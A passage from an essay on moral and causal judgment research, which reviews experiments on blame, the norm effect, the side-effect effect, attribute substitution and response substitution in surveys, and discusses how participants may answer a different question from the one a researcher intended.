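Cushman explains this with two competing mental processes, one that identifies who caused a harm and one that judges a person's state of mind. When Smith dies, people attribute the death to the hazelnuts and not to Brown, which can stop them from considering what Brown was trying to do. When nobody is harmed, there is no cause to look for, so people base their judgment on Brown's intention.

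But participants may have answered a different question. "How much prison time does Brown deserve?" could mean prison time for the attempt or for the death. Prochownik and Cushman (2019), in *Outcomes Speak Louder than Actions?*, repeated the experiment and then asked the people who had read about the death what they thought the question meant. They analysed the answers of 420 people in each condition. Of those who read that Smith survived, 18% gave Brown no prison time.

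| What people thought the prison time was for | Share of participants | Gave no prison time |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt with the poppy seeds | 56.4% | 22% |
| Smith's death | 19.3% | about 63% |
| Both | 24.3% | 43% |

The 63% is not in the paper but follows from its other figures. It makes sense, because Brown did not cause the death. When the researchers left these participants out, 28% of the rest still gave no prison time, significantly more than 18%. Prochownik and Cushman conclude that misreading the question can't fully explain the effect. In an experiment with 1,280 participants and 16 scenarios, they also found that the effect was no smaller when they asked people to consider the complete set of behaviours and facts.

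How people interpreted the question still seems to explain much of the effect. Among those who thought it was only about the attempt, the figures were 22% and 18%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The remaining effect comes from people who said they were considering both the attempt and the death. It is odd that so many of them answered "none" for attempted murder. Some may have worked out what they "must have meant" only after seeing that answer.

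### Malle's four kinds of moral judgment

In *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2021) reviews studies that measured moral judgment by asking, among other things, whether something was bad, forbidden, wrong or blameworthy. He sorts these questions into four classes.

| Class | Typical question | What people judge |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | How bad was it? | Almost anything, including accidents |
| Norm judgment | Is it permissible? | Usually an intentional action, often before anyone does it |
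| Wrongness | Was it morally wrong? | An intentional action that broke a moral norm |
| Blame | How much blame does she deserve? | A person, for their part in what happened |

Some evidence comes from ordinary language. Malle randomly sampled 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English and found only one that arguably referred to unintentional behaviour. People also talk about degrees of badness much more readily than degrees of permissibility, so a seven-point scale from "permissible" to "forbidden" may not match how they think.

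In a 2012 experiment by Linke, which Malle describes, participants judged a theft of clothes worth $1,000 committed by their mother, a classmate or a foreigner. Their closeness to the thief affected how bad they considered the theft, but not how morally wrong they considered it. A researcher who measured only badness might have concluded that people have laxer moral standards for their families.

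The case for separating norm judgments from wrongness judgments is weaker. Malle acknowledges that nobody has compared them systematically, and in Cushman's experiment the figures for permissibility and wrongness were almost identical. However, none of Cushman's stories gave the person a good reason for causing harm. Malle's examples suggest that the two judgments might differ when there is such a reason, since a good enough one can keep a generally forbidden action from being wrong.

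Blame differs from the other classes of judgment because people are expected to be able to give a reason for it. In *A Theory of Blame* (2014), Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe note that someone can say "It's just wrong, I can't tell you why", but that blaming a person without being able to give a reason is socially unacceptable. They propose that people work through a series of questions instead of combining all the components at once, as in Anderson's theory. People ask whether something violated a norm, then whether a person caused it, and then whether that person did it intentionally. If it was intentional, they ask whether the person had a good reason. If it was not, they ask whether the person should have prevented it and whether they could have.

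On this account, a person can be to blame for an accident without having meant any harm. When Jenny burns her partner by accident, participants might think that anyone welding should check whether the metal is hot. The burn then increases blame because it makes her look careless. Kupfer and colleagues cite a study by Kneer and Machery in which people inferred more negligence when the harm was severe. People also recommended harsher punishment for severe harm, even after the researchers corrected for perceived negligence. So perceived carelessness explains only part of the effect of outcomes, at least for punishment.

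### Whether character adds to blame

Knowing that someone is dishonest usually makes us blame them more for leaving a shop without paying. Psychologists disagree about why. Some think blame is mainly a judgment of what kind of person someone is, so a bad character increases it directly. Others think character matters only as evidence, because a dishonest person is less likely to have forgotten to pay. Murray, O'Neill and colleagues call these views the Person Model and the Mental State Model in *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*.

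There is evidence for both. In a 1992 study by Alicke, people thought a speeding driver who caused an accident was more reckless or selfish if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine than to hide an anniversary present. That fits the Mental State Model. So does a 2021 study by Sytsma, in which character no longer affected blame once participants knew the person's motives and intentions. But Woolfolk and colleagues found that people blamed someone for a wrong that fitted his character even when a mind-control drug had forced him to do it.

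Murray and colleagues tried to make the person's intention clear before mentioning character. Their 151 participants read that Jim had taken his roommate's ice cream or spoiled a television show for him, either by accident or on purpose. After rating how much Jim was to blame, they learned something about his character and could revise their rating by up to 3 points in either direction. On average, they raised it by 1.76 points after learning of a vice such as dishonesty and lowered it by 0.52 after learning of a virtue. Their ratings of how intentional the act was did not explain the change.

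In a second experiment with 159 people, a relevant trait, selfishness or selflessness, changed blame by 0.76 points in the expected direction, while an irrelevant one, poor or good hygiene, changed it by 0.14, which was not distinguishable from zero. Murray and colleagues therefore propose a Two Channel Model, in which character can be evidence about intentions but can also affect blame directly if the act expresses a relevant trait.

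These experiments make a direct effect plausible but don't quite prove it. Participants rated Jim's blame, then learned that he was dishonest and received a scale for changing their rating, so they may reasonably have assumed that the researcher thought his dishonesty mattered. The hygiene result shows that they didn't respond to just any information, but participants guessing what the researcher wanted would also have ignored hygiene. Even knowing that the act was intentional, participants might have inferred other things about Jim's mind from his dishonesty, such as that he was less sorry.

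### Judging the parts separately

In *Moral Bookkeeping*, Douven, Hindriks and Wenmackers (2023) propose that people judge an outcome and a person's attitude separately and then add the results. They used a story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe in which a company chairman hears that a profitable programme will also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the harm and approves the programme. In another version, the programme helps the environment, and he is just as indifferent.

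The researchers wrote two similar stories so that each participant could rate one story with only the outcome, another with only the indifference and a third with both. In the outcome-only story, nobody had foreseen the outcome. Ratings ran from −10 (most blame) to 10 (most praise), and the analysis included 251 people. The last two columns below, calculated from the published means, show what adding and equal-weight averaging would predict for the story with both.

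| Outcome | Outcome alone | Indifference alone | Both | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | −1.58 | −3.25 | −3.34 | −4.83 | −2.42 |
| Helpful | 5.34 | −3.25 | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.05 |

Douven and colleagues found no significant difference between people's ratings of the full story and the sums of their separate ratings. A Bayesian test favoured no difference by a factor of 7.8. But both tests combined the harmful and helpful stories, and the sum is too low by 1.49 for harmful outcomes and too high by 0.51 for helpful ones, so the errors partly cancel. They also compared the means for each kind of outcome separately and found no significant difference, but the individual ratings varied widely.

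Averaging does about as well, missing by 0.92 for harmful outcomes and 0.53 for helpful ones. The researchers also showed that outcome and attitude together predict the full rating much better than either does alone. This result doesn't help us choose between adding and averaging, because an average of two numbers is half their sum, and a regression can multiply its predictors by any constant.

An earlier test of theirs also hints at averaging. When the same people rated the parts and the whole of each story, they tended to judge indifference to a harmful outcome more harshly by itself than together with the decision that caused the harm. Douven and colleagues found this paradoxical, since two wrongs should be worse than one. But if people average, they will rate the combination less harshly whenever the outcome alone seems less bad than the indifference. The ratings could also have influenced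 one another, so the researchers used different stories in the main experiment.

The table shows that participants gave 5.34 points of praise to a chairman who helped the environment without knowing it, even though many philosophers think praise requires a good intention. Douven and colleagues consider this praise a bias and suggest that good news puts people in a generous mood. But participants may also have used the only scale they had to report that the outcome was good. In Malle's terms, they would then have been evaluating an event rather than praising a person.

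### When a blame rating is a mistake

Suppose a dishonest man trips on a paving stone that he could not have known was loose and breaks his neighbour's window. A participant gives him 3 out of 10 for blame. Under Anderson's rule, the participant could be faithfully reporting a blame judgment that averages no responsibility with a fairly bad consequence. A researcher who took the 3 as a measure of responsibility alone would then be mistaken. Under Cushman's theory, the broken window can similarly raise blame without making the man's behaviour wrong, so it would be a mistake to use blame ratings to measure wrongness, or the reverse.

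According to Malle and colleagues, there are no grounds for blaming a man who could not have prevented an accident. On that view, the rating of 3 is unwarranted unless the participant thinks the man should have watched where he was going. Douven and colleagues would also call the rating biased, because the man neither intended nor foresaw the damage.

Suppose the participant raises the rating to 4 after learning that the man is dishonest. If blame is a judgment of the whole person, as in the Person Model, this may be appropriate. Under the Mental State Model it is a mistake, because everyone already knows that he tripped. The extra point is also unjustified under the Two Channel Model, since dishonesty doesn't make people trip, but extra blame would be justified if he had stolen something.

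These theories mainly describe how people judge. To call a rating mistaken, we also need a view about what blame should depend on, and a participant may not share the researcher's view. Asking whether the man could have avoided the accident would at least show whether the participant disagrees about the facts or about what blame is.

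## Questions about cause and intention answered as questions about blame

Blame depends partly on whether someone caused a harm and whether they meant to. Researchers often ask about cause and intention separately, because both seem like matters of fact. But people's answers can change when the only difference between two cases is that somebody did something wrong in one of them.

The best-known example is in Knobe and Fraser's *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (2008). The receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. Both groups take them, although the receptionist has sent the professors several reminders. One Monday, Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen. Later that day, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left.

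Professor Smith and an assistant each took one pen, so they contributed equally to a shortage. Eighteen students rated separately how far they agreed that each person caused the problem, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Psychologists call this difference the norm effect.

*Person as scientist, person as moralist* (Knobe, 2010) describes another study, in which participants learned that professors always took pens and assistants never did. They still saw the professor as more of a cause. This result counts against the explanation that people pick the professor simply because a professor taking an assistant's pen could seem unusual.

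### Who caused it, or who is accountable?

The psychologists Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann think that many participants answer a different question from the one the researcher had in mind. They first argued for this in *Do Social Norms Influence Causal Inferences?* (2014). Their explanation has four premises:

1. When "cause" refers to something a person did, it has two meanings. It can mean that the action helped to bring about an outcome, or that the person is accountable for it.
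2. People choose the meaning that fits the context. A story about a rule, repeated reminders and a professor who ignores them makes accountability the natural topic.
3. The professor is more accountable than the assistant, because only the professor broke the rule.
4. So people who believe that the two contributed equally will still give the professor a higher rating.

If this is right, participants are reporting accountability, perhaps quite accurately, although the question was meant to measure causal contribution. Their ratings therefore do not show that the broken rule changed anyone's beliefs about what led to the shortage.

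Most of the argument depends on the second premise. Knobe, who rejects this kind of explanation, gives a good example of how it could work. Suppose the only bathroom in your building has been out of order and boarded up for three years, and a questionnaire asks whether there is a bathroom in your building. You might well tick "no" because you assume the questioner means a bathroom people can use. Your answer wouldn't show that you have an unusual concept of a bathroom.

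Samland and Waldmann tested their explanation by making the causal meaning of the test questions clearer. In *Highlighting the causal meaning of causal test questions in contexts of norm violations* (2015), they emphasized the causal mechanism more in the stories and asked less ambiguous questions. Both changes weakened the influence of the norm.

*How prescriptive norms influence causal inferences* (2016) described two gardeners who each put a fertiliser on the same plants. The owner had told them both to use one product, but one gardener used another, and the combination damaged the plants. Participants tended to pick the gardener who broke the rule as the cause. The broken rule no longer had this effect when the question was about the fertilisers instead of the gardeners, and it did not raise participants' estimates of how much each factor contributed to the damage (causal strength). Participants'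 judgments also depended on whether the gardener knew about the rule. We should expect this if people are judging accountability, because ignorance is often an excuse.

Schwenkler and Sievers point out in *Cause, ‘Cause’, and Norm* that experimenters have mostly asked about "cause", although we usually describe causation with more specific words, such as "push", "break" or "take". They changed the verb and rewrote the pen story so that it says only that the professor and the assistant each went to look for a pen, which leaves participants to infer who took one. Professors may use the pens in one version but not in the other. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7.

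| Statement | Professor may not use the pens | Professor may use the pens |
|---|---|---|
| Professor Smith caused the problem | 5.32 | 3.70 |
| Professor Smith took a pen from the desk | 5.82 | 5.97 |

The rule against taking pens changed ratings of "caused" by 1.62 points but had no detectable effect on ratings of "took". In later experiments, the effect of norms was again absent for many other verbs and appeared only for verbs with a negative meaning. One participant wrote to the researchers that the professor helped cause the problem "since he wasn't supposed to take a pen", which sounds much more like a remark about fault than about the supply of pens.

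But the two statements differ in more than the verb, because the shortage resulted from what two people did, while taking a pen is something the professor did alone. Schwenkler and Sievers concede that some theories in which norms affect causal judgment would not predict an effect on "took". They also excluded 55 of their 126 participants for failing a comprehension check, so the table covers only the more careful readers.

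### Norms as part of causal judgment

Knobe and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock think that participants do answer the causal question, and that norms affect how they answer it. In *Cause and Norm* (2009), they argue that people judge causes by imagining how things could have gone differently, and that a broken rule draws people's attention to the possibility that nobody broke it.

Icard and colleagues later made one version of this idea more precise. They propose that people judge an abnormal action by whether it was necessary for the outcome, and a normal one by whether it was sufficient. Suppose only two pens were left on the desk. If the professor had not taken one, the receptionist would have had a pen, so the professor's action was necessary for the problem. The assistant's action was also necessary, but because it was normal, people judge it by whether it would have caused the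 problem by itself. It would not have, since one pen would have remained. People therefore give the professor a high rating and the assistant a low one, although both actions were necessary and neither was sufficient.

This view is consistent with the strength estimates from the fertiliser experiment. People may know that both gardeners contributed, and the norm may affect only which contribution they pick out as *the* cause. A norm effect would count against the view in a case where obeying the rule would not have changed the outcome, because imagining that everyone obeyed would then give people no reason to pick out the rule-breaker.

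There is good evidence that accountability can't be the whole explanation. In *Immoral professors and malfunctioning tools* (2019), Kominsky and Phillips found that people also see a malfunctioning artifact as more of a cause than one that works properly. A faulty part violates a kind of norm, but nobody holds it morally accountable. Samland and Waldmann could reply that their explanation covers only human actions, and that a different process produces similar ratings for machines. That is possible, but it requires two explanations for what looks like one effect.

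### A wish to blame

Mark Alicke, whose study of a speeding driver came up in the discussion of blame, thinks the norm effect is a mistake in people's judgment. On his account, people disapprove of the rule-breaker and want to blame them. Blame requires a causal connection, so they exaggerate that connection to justify it. Unlike in Samland and Waldmann's explanation, participants understand the question as the researcher meant it, but their desire to blame distorts their answers. That desire should also distort their estimates of causal strength, but in the fertiliser experiment it did not.

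The view would also be hard to defend if the norm effect appeared where there was nothing to blame anyone for. Knobe suggests changing the pen story so that the receptionist was planning to stab the head of the department in the eye with a pen. The missing pens now prevent an injury. In experiments by Hitchcock and Knobe where a bad action similarly led to a good outcome, participants still saw the person who acted badly as more of a cause. It is hard to see how crediting someone with a good outcome could help to justify blaming them.

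The same result is hard to explain on Samland and Waldmann's account. People can be accountable for good outcomes as well as bad ones, but breaking a rule is an odd reason to give someone more of the credit for a good outcome.

### What if "cause" partly means "responsible"?

Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose think that participants understand the question and answer it correctly, because the ordinary word "cause" is partly about responsibility. To say that Professor Smith caused the problem is, on this view, roughly to say that Professor Smith is responsible for it. Research on large collections of text lends this some support. Schwenkler and Sievers cite a study by Sytsma and others which suggests that "cause", unlike similar verbs such as "produce" or "lead to", is most often used to assign responsibility for something bad.

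This is close to Samland and Waldmann's explanation, since on both views the ratings reflect responsibility. The two views differ on whether "cause" also has a purely descriptive meaning that participants would use if the context made it clear. If it does, a researcher who wants to measure causal contribution can keep the word and make the story's context clearer. Otherwise, the researcher needs a different word.

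Sytsma and his co-authors accept that some things that affect blame should not affect judgments of cause. A person's gender or general character, for example, is irrelevant to responsibility for an accident, so it should not change people's ratings unless it leads them to infer something relevant. If it changed the ratings without such an inference, that would count against the view. Alicke seemed to have found such a case, because people saw the driver with the cocaine as more of a cause of the accident than the driver with the present. When Sytsma repeated the study, however, participants also thought the driver with the cocaine was worse at driving, which is relevant. Sytsma also found that breaking a norm had only a marginal direct effect on judgments of cause once the stories made clear what the person knew and wanted.

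### Rules with no purpose

A fairer test needs a rule that has nothing to do with the harm. *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias* (Güver and Kneer, 2025) starts from a story in which Mark is rollerblading on a footpath behind Lauren. A cat jumps out of the bushes, Lauren steps aside in surprise, and Mark runs into her. Most people say that the cat caused the accident. When the story includes a rule against rollerblading on the footpath, most people say that Mark caused it.

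Now suppose the rule only requires rollerbladers to wear helmets, and Mark is not wearing one. The rule is sensible, but a helmet on Mark would not have protected Lauren. Or suppose rollerbladers may use the path unless they are wearing a grey shirt, and Mark's shirt is grey. This rule has no apparent purpose. In five experiments with 2,688 participants, Güver and Kneer found that people who broke irrelevant or silly rules like these still seemed more of a cause. Participants' beliefs about whether the person wanted the harm, foresaw it or should have foreseen it did not explain the effect.

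This is a serious problem for Sytsma and his co-authors, who hold that the broken rule must be connected to the outcome. They could accept anything that makes a person *seem* more responsible as a legitimate influence on judgments of cause, but Güver and Kneer point out that they would then have to accept sexist judgments of blame too.

Güver and Kneer think that their result also counts against Hitchcock and Knobe, since Mark would have hit Lauren even if he had been wearing a blue shirt. This is less clear, because Mark could have obeyed the rule by staying off the path instead of changing shirts, and then there would have been no accident. Participants who imagined this would have a reason to call Mark the cause, however silly the rule was. To exclude this explanation, the experimenter would need a rule that Mark could only have obeyed while rollerblading in the same place.

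Güver and Kneer see their findings as support for Alicke's view, but they accept that Samland and Waldmann can also explain the effect of silly rules. If participants take the question to be about accountability, their ratings will reflect whatever makes a person seem accountable, whether or not it should. So we can't tell from this test whether people misjudged the cause or answered a different question. Some participants may also have given weight to the shirt rule only because the researchers mentioned it in such a short story.

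### The chairman who did not care

Knobe found a similar effect for intention in 2003, using the company chairman described earlier, who starts a profitable programme without caring what it does to the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of participants said he harmed it intentionally. When the programme helped the environment, only 23% said he helped it intentionally. People are more likely to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is bad, which is known as the *side-effect effect*. It also appears with other stories, in Hindi, and with four-year-olds.

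How strongly people agree depends on the wording. People tend to agree that the chairman "decided" to harm the environment but disagree that the chairman "decided" to help it. When asked whether the chairman "intended" the outcome, people on average do not agree in either case, although they disagree less when the outcome is harmful. A researcher who asked whether the harm was "intentional" would therefore conclude that most people think it was, while one who asked whether the chairman "intended" it would conclude that most people do not.

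The philosophers Fred Adams and Annie Steadman explained the side-effect effect much as Samland and Waldmann explain the norm effect. Saying that the chairman did not intentionally harm the environment sounds like an excuse. Participants who think he deserves blame don't want to excuse him, so they answer "intentional", the only critical answer they can give. Survey researchers have similarly found that people use questions to express opinions nobody asked for.

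If Adams and Steadman are right, people who blame the chairman more should be more likely to say he acted intentionally. Knobe describes an unpublished experiment by Keys and Pizarro that varied the chairman's character. Participants blamed a nasty chairman more than a nice one, but were not significantly more likely to say that the nasty one acted intentionally. This result also counts against the idea that a wish to blame distorts judgments of intention. Guglielmo and Malle found that people are generally quicker to judge whether an action was intentional than to judge blame, so the blame may come too late to influence the answer.

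Knobe has another argument against Adams and Steadman. People are willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment "in order to" increase profits, but not that he helped the environment "in order to" increase profits. Nobody would excuse the chairman by saying "he didn't do it in order to increase profits", so a reluctance to excuse him can't explain the difference.

### Letting people express blame first

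A more direct test is to give participants another way to blame the chairman. If they said "intentional" only because they had no other way to blame him, they should stop saying it when they have one. In 2007, Nichols and Ulatowski let people choose between two statements. Both said that the chairman was responsible for the harm, but one said that it was intentional and the other that it was not. Nichols and Ulatowski expected most people to choose "not intentional", but people were as likely to say that the harm was intentional as in the original study.

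Lindauer and Southwood (2021) suspected that "responsible" was too mild. They asked people how much they agreed that the chairman "didn't intentionally harm the environment" but harmed it knowingly, was morally responsible and should be blamed. People tended to agree, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of people who read about the helpful programme and rated the plain statement that he didn't intentionally help. Lindauer and Southwood concluded that the side-effect effect disappears once people can express strong enough blame.

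But their statement combines several claims. Someone who strongly believes the chairman deserves blame, and also thinks the harm was intentional, might agree with the whole statement because most of it seems right. Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler tested this with three studies in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*

In the first study, 67 people ranked four statements covering every combination of intention and responsibility. About 52% ranked "intentional and responsible" first, and 21% ranked "not intentional but responsible" first. The two statements blame the chairman equally, so people didn't need to say "intentional" to express blame.

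In the second study, people rated the same four statements, either all together or only one of them. They did not agree less that the harm was intentional when the alternatives were on the same page, though they should have if they agreed only because they had no other way to condemn it. People also tended again to agree that the harm was not intentional but the chairman was to blame, as Lindauer and Southwood had found.

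In the third study, 54 people first rated whether the chairman was responsible and should be blamed, and then whether the harm was intentional. They still tended to agree that it was. No one agreed with the statement about blame and then disagreed with the one about intention, the combination of answers Adams and Steadman would expect.

The third study is weaker evidence than it seems, because it had no comparison group that rated intention alone, so a modest reduction in the effect would have gone unnoticed. Some people may also have called the harm intentional to be consistent with their previous answer, that the chairman deserved blame. Still, the three studies and the experiment by Nichols and Ulatowski together make it unlikely that people call the harm intentional only because they have no other way to express blame.

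### Two meanings of "intentionally"

In the second study, half of the 50 people who rated all four statements together agreed both that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally and that he did not harm it intentionally. Few people agreed with both statements in other contradictory pairs, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason.

Sytsma and colleagues consider the possibility that "did not … but" can mean "did not merely", as in "Jane didn't make dinner, but prepared a sumptuous feast". Participants may have meant that the chairman did something even worse than harming the environment intentionally. But then the two statements would mean almost the same thing, and it is not obvious why people in the first study so clearly preferred one.

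"Intentionally" may also have two meanings. In a narrow sense, people bring something about intentionally only if they want it or choose it as a means to something else. In a wide sense, they need only know it will happen and be to blame for it. The chairman harmed the environment intentionally only in the wide sense, so someone who switches between the two senses can agree with both statements. When Nichols and Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers, those who said "not intentional" tended to mention the chairman's motives, while those who said "intentional" tended to mention what he knew. But on this account, people who agree with both statements would have to change the meaning of the word from one line of the page to the next.

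On this account, participants answer sincerely, and the problem is the word "intentionally". A researcher who wants to know whether people think the chairman was trying to cause the harm could ask that directly, and ask separately whether the chairman knew it would happen.

In *Philosophy's New Challenge*, Pinillos, Smith and colleagues found that people who judge the case under better conditions for thinking are more likely to agree with philosophers, who have mostly denied that the goodness or badness of a side effect affects whether it is intentional. The side-effect effect may therefore be partly a product of hasty judgment. But the careful participants may instead have settled on the narrow meaning of "intentional", in which case they answered a different question from the hasty ones and corrected no mistake.

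### What a change of wording can show

When a new wording makes an effect disappear, the experiment shows only that the two questions differ. It doesn't show that the new question measures what people really think or that the old one was contaminated. A norm affects judgments about the gardener but not about the fertiliser, and Samland and Waldmann take the answers about the fertiliser to be closer to people's causal beliefs. A critic could say that the fertiliser broke no rule, so the question about it left out the norm violation whose effect the researchers wanted to study.

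To find out whether a question measures causal contribution, a researcher has to vary the contribution itself. Showing that norms don't affect the answers is not enough, because they also wouldn't affect answers to an unrelated question, such as how many letters are in the professor's name. In the pen story, the researcher could say that the professor's pen had run dry, so leaving it on the desk would not have helped the receptionist. The professor would still have broken the rule but would no longer have contributed to the problem. People judging contribution should then give the professor a very low rating, while people judging misconduct would have no reason to change theirs.

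Even then, the researcher has to determine which quantity is the target, and is not always free to choose it. Güver and Kneer explain in *Causation and the Silly Norm Effect* that criminal law purports to use many words in their everyday sense, and that juries apply them. If the everyday sense of "cause" includes responsibility, a juror who calls the rule-breaker the cause has used the word correctly. But if the jury is supposed to establish what led to the harm and consider fault separately, the broken rule may count against the defendant twice.

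## Easier questions and unasked opinions

Words like "blame" and "cause" may have several meanings, which makes it hard to say when someone has answered the wrong question. But people also answer a different question when the wording is much clearer, such as how likely something is, how good a snack looks or how large the number 9 is. They may judge something easier instead, use the question to express another opinion, let a general impression affect a specific rating, or take a cue from the response scale. Any of these can produce a misleading number, but researchers can often tell them apart by changing the survey and seeing how the answers change.

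### Judging something easier

In 2002, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that many errors of intuition come from *attribute substitution*. Kahneman explained the idea in his Nobel lecture that year, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*. A person who has to assess one attribute of something instead assesses a related one that comes to mind more readily. For example, someone estimating how many long-distance relationships end within a year may rely on how easily they can think of quick break-ups.

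Kahneman and Frederick set three conditions for substituting an easier question. The attribute asked about must be hard to access, so people don't substitute when asked for their birthday or whether they feel thirsty. A related attribute must come to mind easily, either because people assess it automatically or because something has just drawn their attention to it. Finally, the person must fail to catch the substitution through slower, more deliberate thinking.

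Kahneman and Amos Tversky had already published a strict test in 1973. They described a fictional graduate student, Tom W., as intelligent, tidy and uncreative, with little sympathy for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how much Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated the share of students in each field. A third group, all graduate students in psychology, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. These psychology students knew that the description dated from Tom's high school years and relied on personality tests of doubtful validity.

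With such poor evidence about Tom, the third group should have relied mostly on the size of each field. Tom resembled students in the smaller fields more (the correlation between resemblance and size was −0.65), so the fields he resembled most should generally have been ranked as less likely. Instead, the average rankings for likelihood and resemblance had a correlation of 0.97, so the third group had apparently answered the first group's question about resemblance.

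That number does not show that everyone did so. Suppose four-fifths of the third group ranked the fields by resemblance alone and the other fifth by size alone. If the two sets of rankings were equally spread out, the correlation would still be above 0.97. It would be just as high if no one substituted completely and every participant instead took a weighted average, with a weight of 0.8 on resemblance and 0.2 on size.

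A more basic objection is that participants may have taken "likely" to mean something like "in keeping with the description", and answered that question correctly. This is plausible in the case of Linda, another of Kahneman and Tversky's characters, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. When people ranked statements about her by probability, 89% put "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Read literally, that ranking is wrong, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. But with both statements on the list, some people may have read the shorter one as "bank teller and *not* active in the feminist movement", which could be less probable than the longer one.

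Kahneman accepts that people sometimes interpret a question differently from how it was meant. When asked how probable it is that a basketball team will win, they might reasonably take the question to be about the relative strength of the teams. But he thinks it very unlikely that educated people mean similarity by probability. He compares their mistake to an optical illusion in which perspective makes two horses drawn the same size appear to differ. People asked to judge the size of the horses on the page report how big they look in the scene, although they know the difference between a horse and a picture of one. He thinks people likewise understand the question about Tom but don't notice that they are answering another.

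Kahneman adds that people who do notice the discrepancy adjust or abandon their answer. The two explanations therefore predict different responses to a reminder that few people study library science. Someone who substituted resemblance for likelihood should want to change the ranking, but someone who meant "in keeping with the description" has no reason to, except perhaps to please the researcher.

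Another experiment varied how readily the easier attribute came to mind. Strack, Martin and Schwarz asked students how happy they were with their lives and how many dates they had been on in the last month. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but their correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. The wording was the same in both versions, so an unusual but fixed concept of happiness can't explain the difference. The students who had just counted their dates seem to have used their feelings about their love lives to judge their lives in general.

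### Expressing an opinion nobody asked for

People who call a harm "intentional" only to express blame would be using *response substitution*, David Gal and Derek Rucker's term for answering a question in a way that expresses an opinion nobody asked for. In their example, a diner enjoys her meal but gets terrible service. The restaurant's survey covers only the food, so she gives the food a bad rating. Unlike someone who substitutes an easier attribute, she has no trouble judging the food.

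Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes the three experiments that Gal and Rucker published in 2011. In the first, Anne and Jane each treat their friends to a fondue dinner. Anne spends $250 on a fondue set that she never uses again, and Jane spends the same amount at a restaurant. Participants considered only Anne wasteful. They also rated her as less intelligent, but only if they rated her intelligence before her wastefulness.

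The direction of this effect is the best evidence of its cause. If participants had been using wastefulness as an easy substitute for intelligence, rating wastefulness first would have brought it to mind and lowered the intelligence ratings, just as counting dates changed what students said about their happiness. Instead, the intelligence ratings rose, as expected if participants had already said what they wanted to say about Anne. However, participants may also have taken the separate question about wastefulness as a sign that they should ignore it when judging intelligence.

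The other two experiments are less open to this objection, because they gave some people only a general promise that they could add comments at the end. In one, participants learned that a company was either moral or immoral, then judged the quality of its snack bar from pictures. Mays (2010), in *Companies*, a summary from the researchers' business school, reports that people who cared a lot about a company's morals rated the immoral company's product lower than people who cared less. The promise of a comment box significantly reduced this tendency. Participants learned nothing from the promise about what "quality" meant, so it probably worked by giving them somewhere else to complain.

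In the last experiment, people imagined excellent food and service at a newly renovated restaurant, then answered a survey that asked only about its décor and lighting. Response substitution also occurred with praise. Participants who thought their answer was likely to convey their attitude to the restaurant rated the décor more highly when they did not expect a chance to comment. The researchers did not assign this belief at random, so these participants may have differed from the others in other ways.

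Gal suggests that people may come to believe what they say. For example, a diner who gives good food a low rating to punish a rude waiter might later remember the food as bad, and sincerely rate it low in a second survey.

Some answers are hard to explain except as expressions of an opinion that wasn't asked for. Schaffner and Luks showed Americans photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's and Donald Trump's inaugurations and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was obviously smaller, but about 15% of Republicans picked it, compared with 4% of Democrats. The question was already easy, so respondents had no need to substitute an easier one.

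An answer that surprises researchers may still be sincere. Graham and Yair (2023) studied Americans who endorsed the "big lie", the false claim that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election. They tried two ways of encouraging people to be honest and two ways of reducing response substitution. They also used a list experiment, in which people report only how many of several statements they agree with, so nobody can tell which ones. None of the five methods produced evidence that people were claiming to believe something they did not.

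### "Did this change your mind?"

In 2017, Roy Moore, the Republican candidate for senator in Alabama, was accused of sexual misconduct against underage women. A polling firm asked 575 registered voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support him. 29% answered "more likely", 38% "less likely" and 33% "no difference". The 29% appalled many commentators. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, suggest that these voters were saying they supported Moore anyway.

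The two political scientists let Y(1) be a person's support for Moore given that they know about the allegations, and Y(0) what their support would be if they did not. The poll asks whether Y(1) − Y(0) is positive, negative or zero. If a voter's support has dropped from 7 to 6 on a seven-point scale, the correct answer is "less likely". But if the voter wants to report the 6, which is still strong support, the closest available answer is "more likely".

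To test this, Graham and Coppock used news that participants had probably not heard, such as an accusation of sexual harassment against Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota. When asked directly, 87% of Democrats said that the accusation made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said that it made no difference. In a randomised experiment with other participants, only half read about the accusation before rating their support for him from 1 to 7. The accusation lowered support among Republicans by 2.01 points. It had no detectable effect among Democrats (0.02 points), presumably because few of them would have voted for Cornish anyway. A researcher relying on the direct question would therefore have been wrong about which party's supporters changed their minds.

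Letting people state their level of support first made their answers to the direct question more accurate. On a scale from −1 (everyone says "less likely") to 1 (everyone says "more likely"), the Democrats' average rose from −0.85 to −0.61. The Republicans' average fell by 0.24, although the evidence for this was weaker. Across nine pieces of information, stating an opinion first reduced by 10 percentage points the share of answers that reported any change. The drop was 14 points for Democrats, 8 for Republicans and only 2 for independents, who may have had less to express.

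Graham and Coppock recommend replacing the direct question with what they call the *counterfactual format*. The survey reminds people of the news and asks how much they support the candidate. It then asks them to imagine not knowing the news and say how they would have answered. The researcher subtracts the second answer from the first. People no longer have to form two opinions and compare them in a single step, and they get to say how much they support the candidate now.

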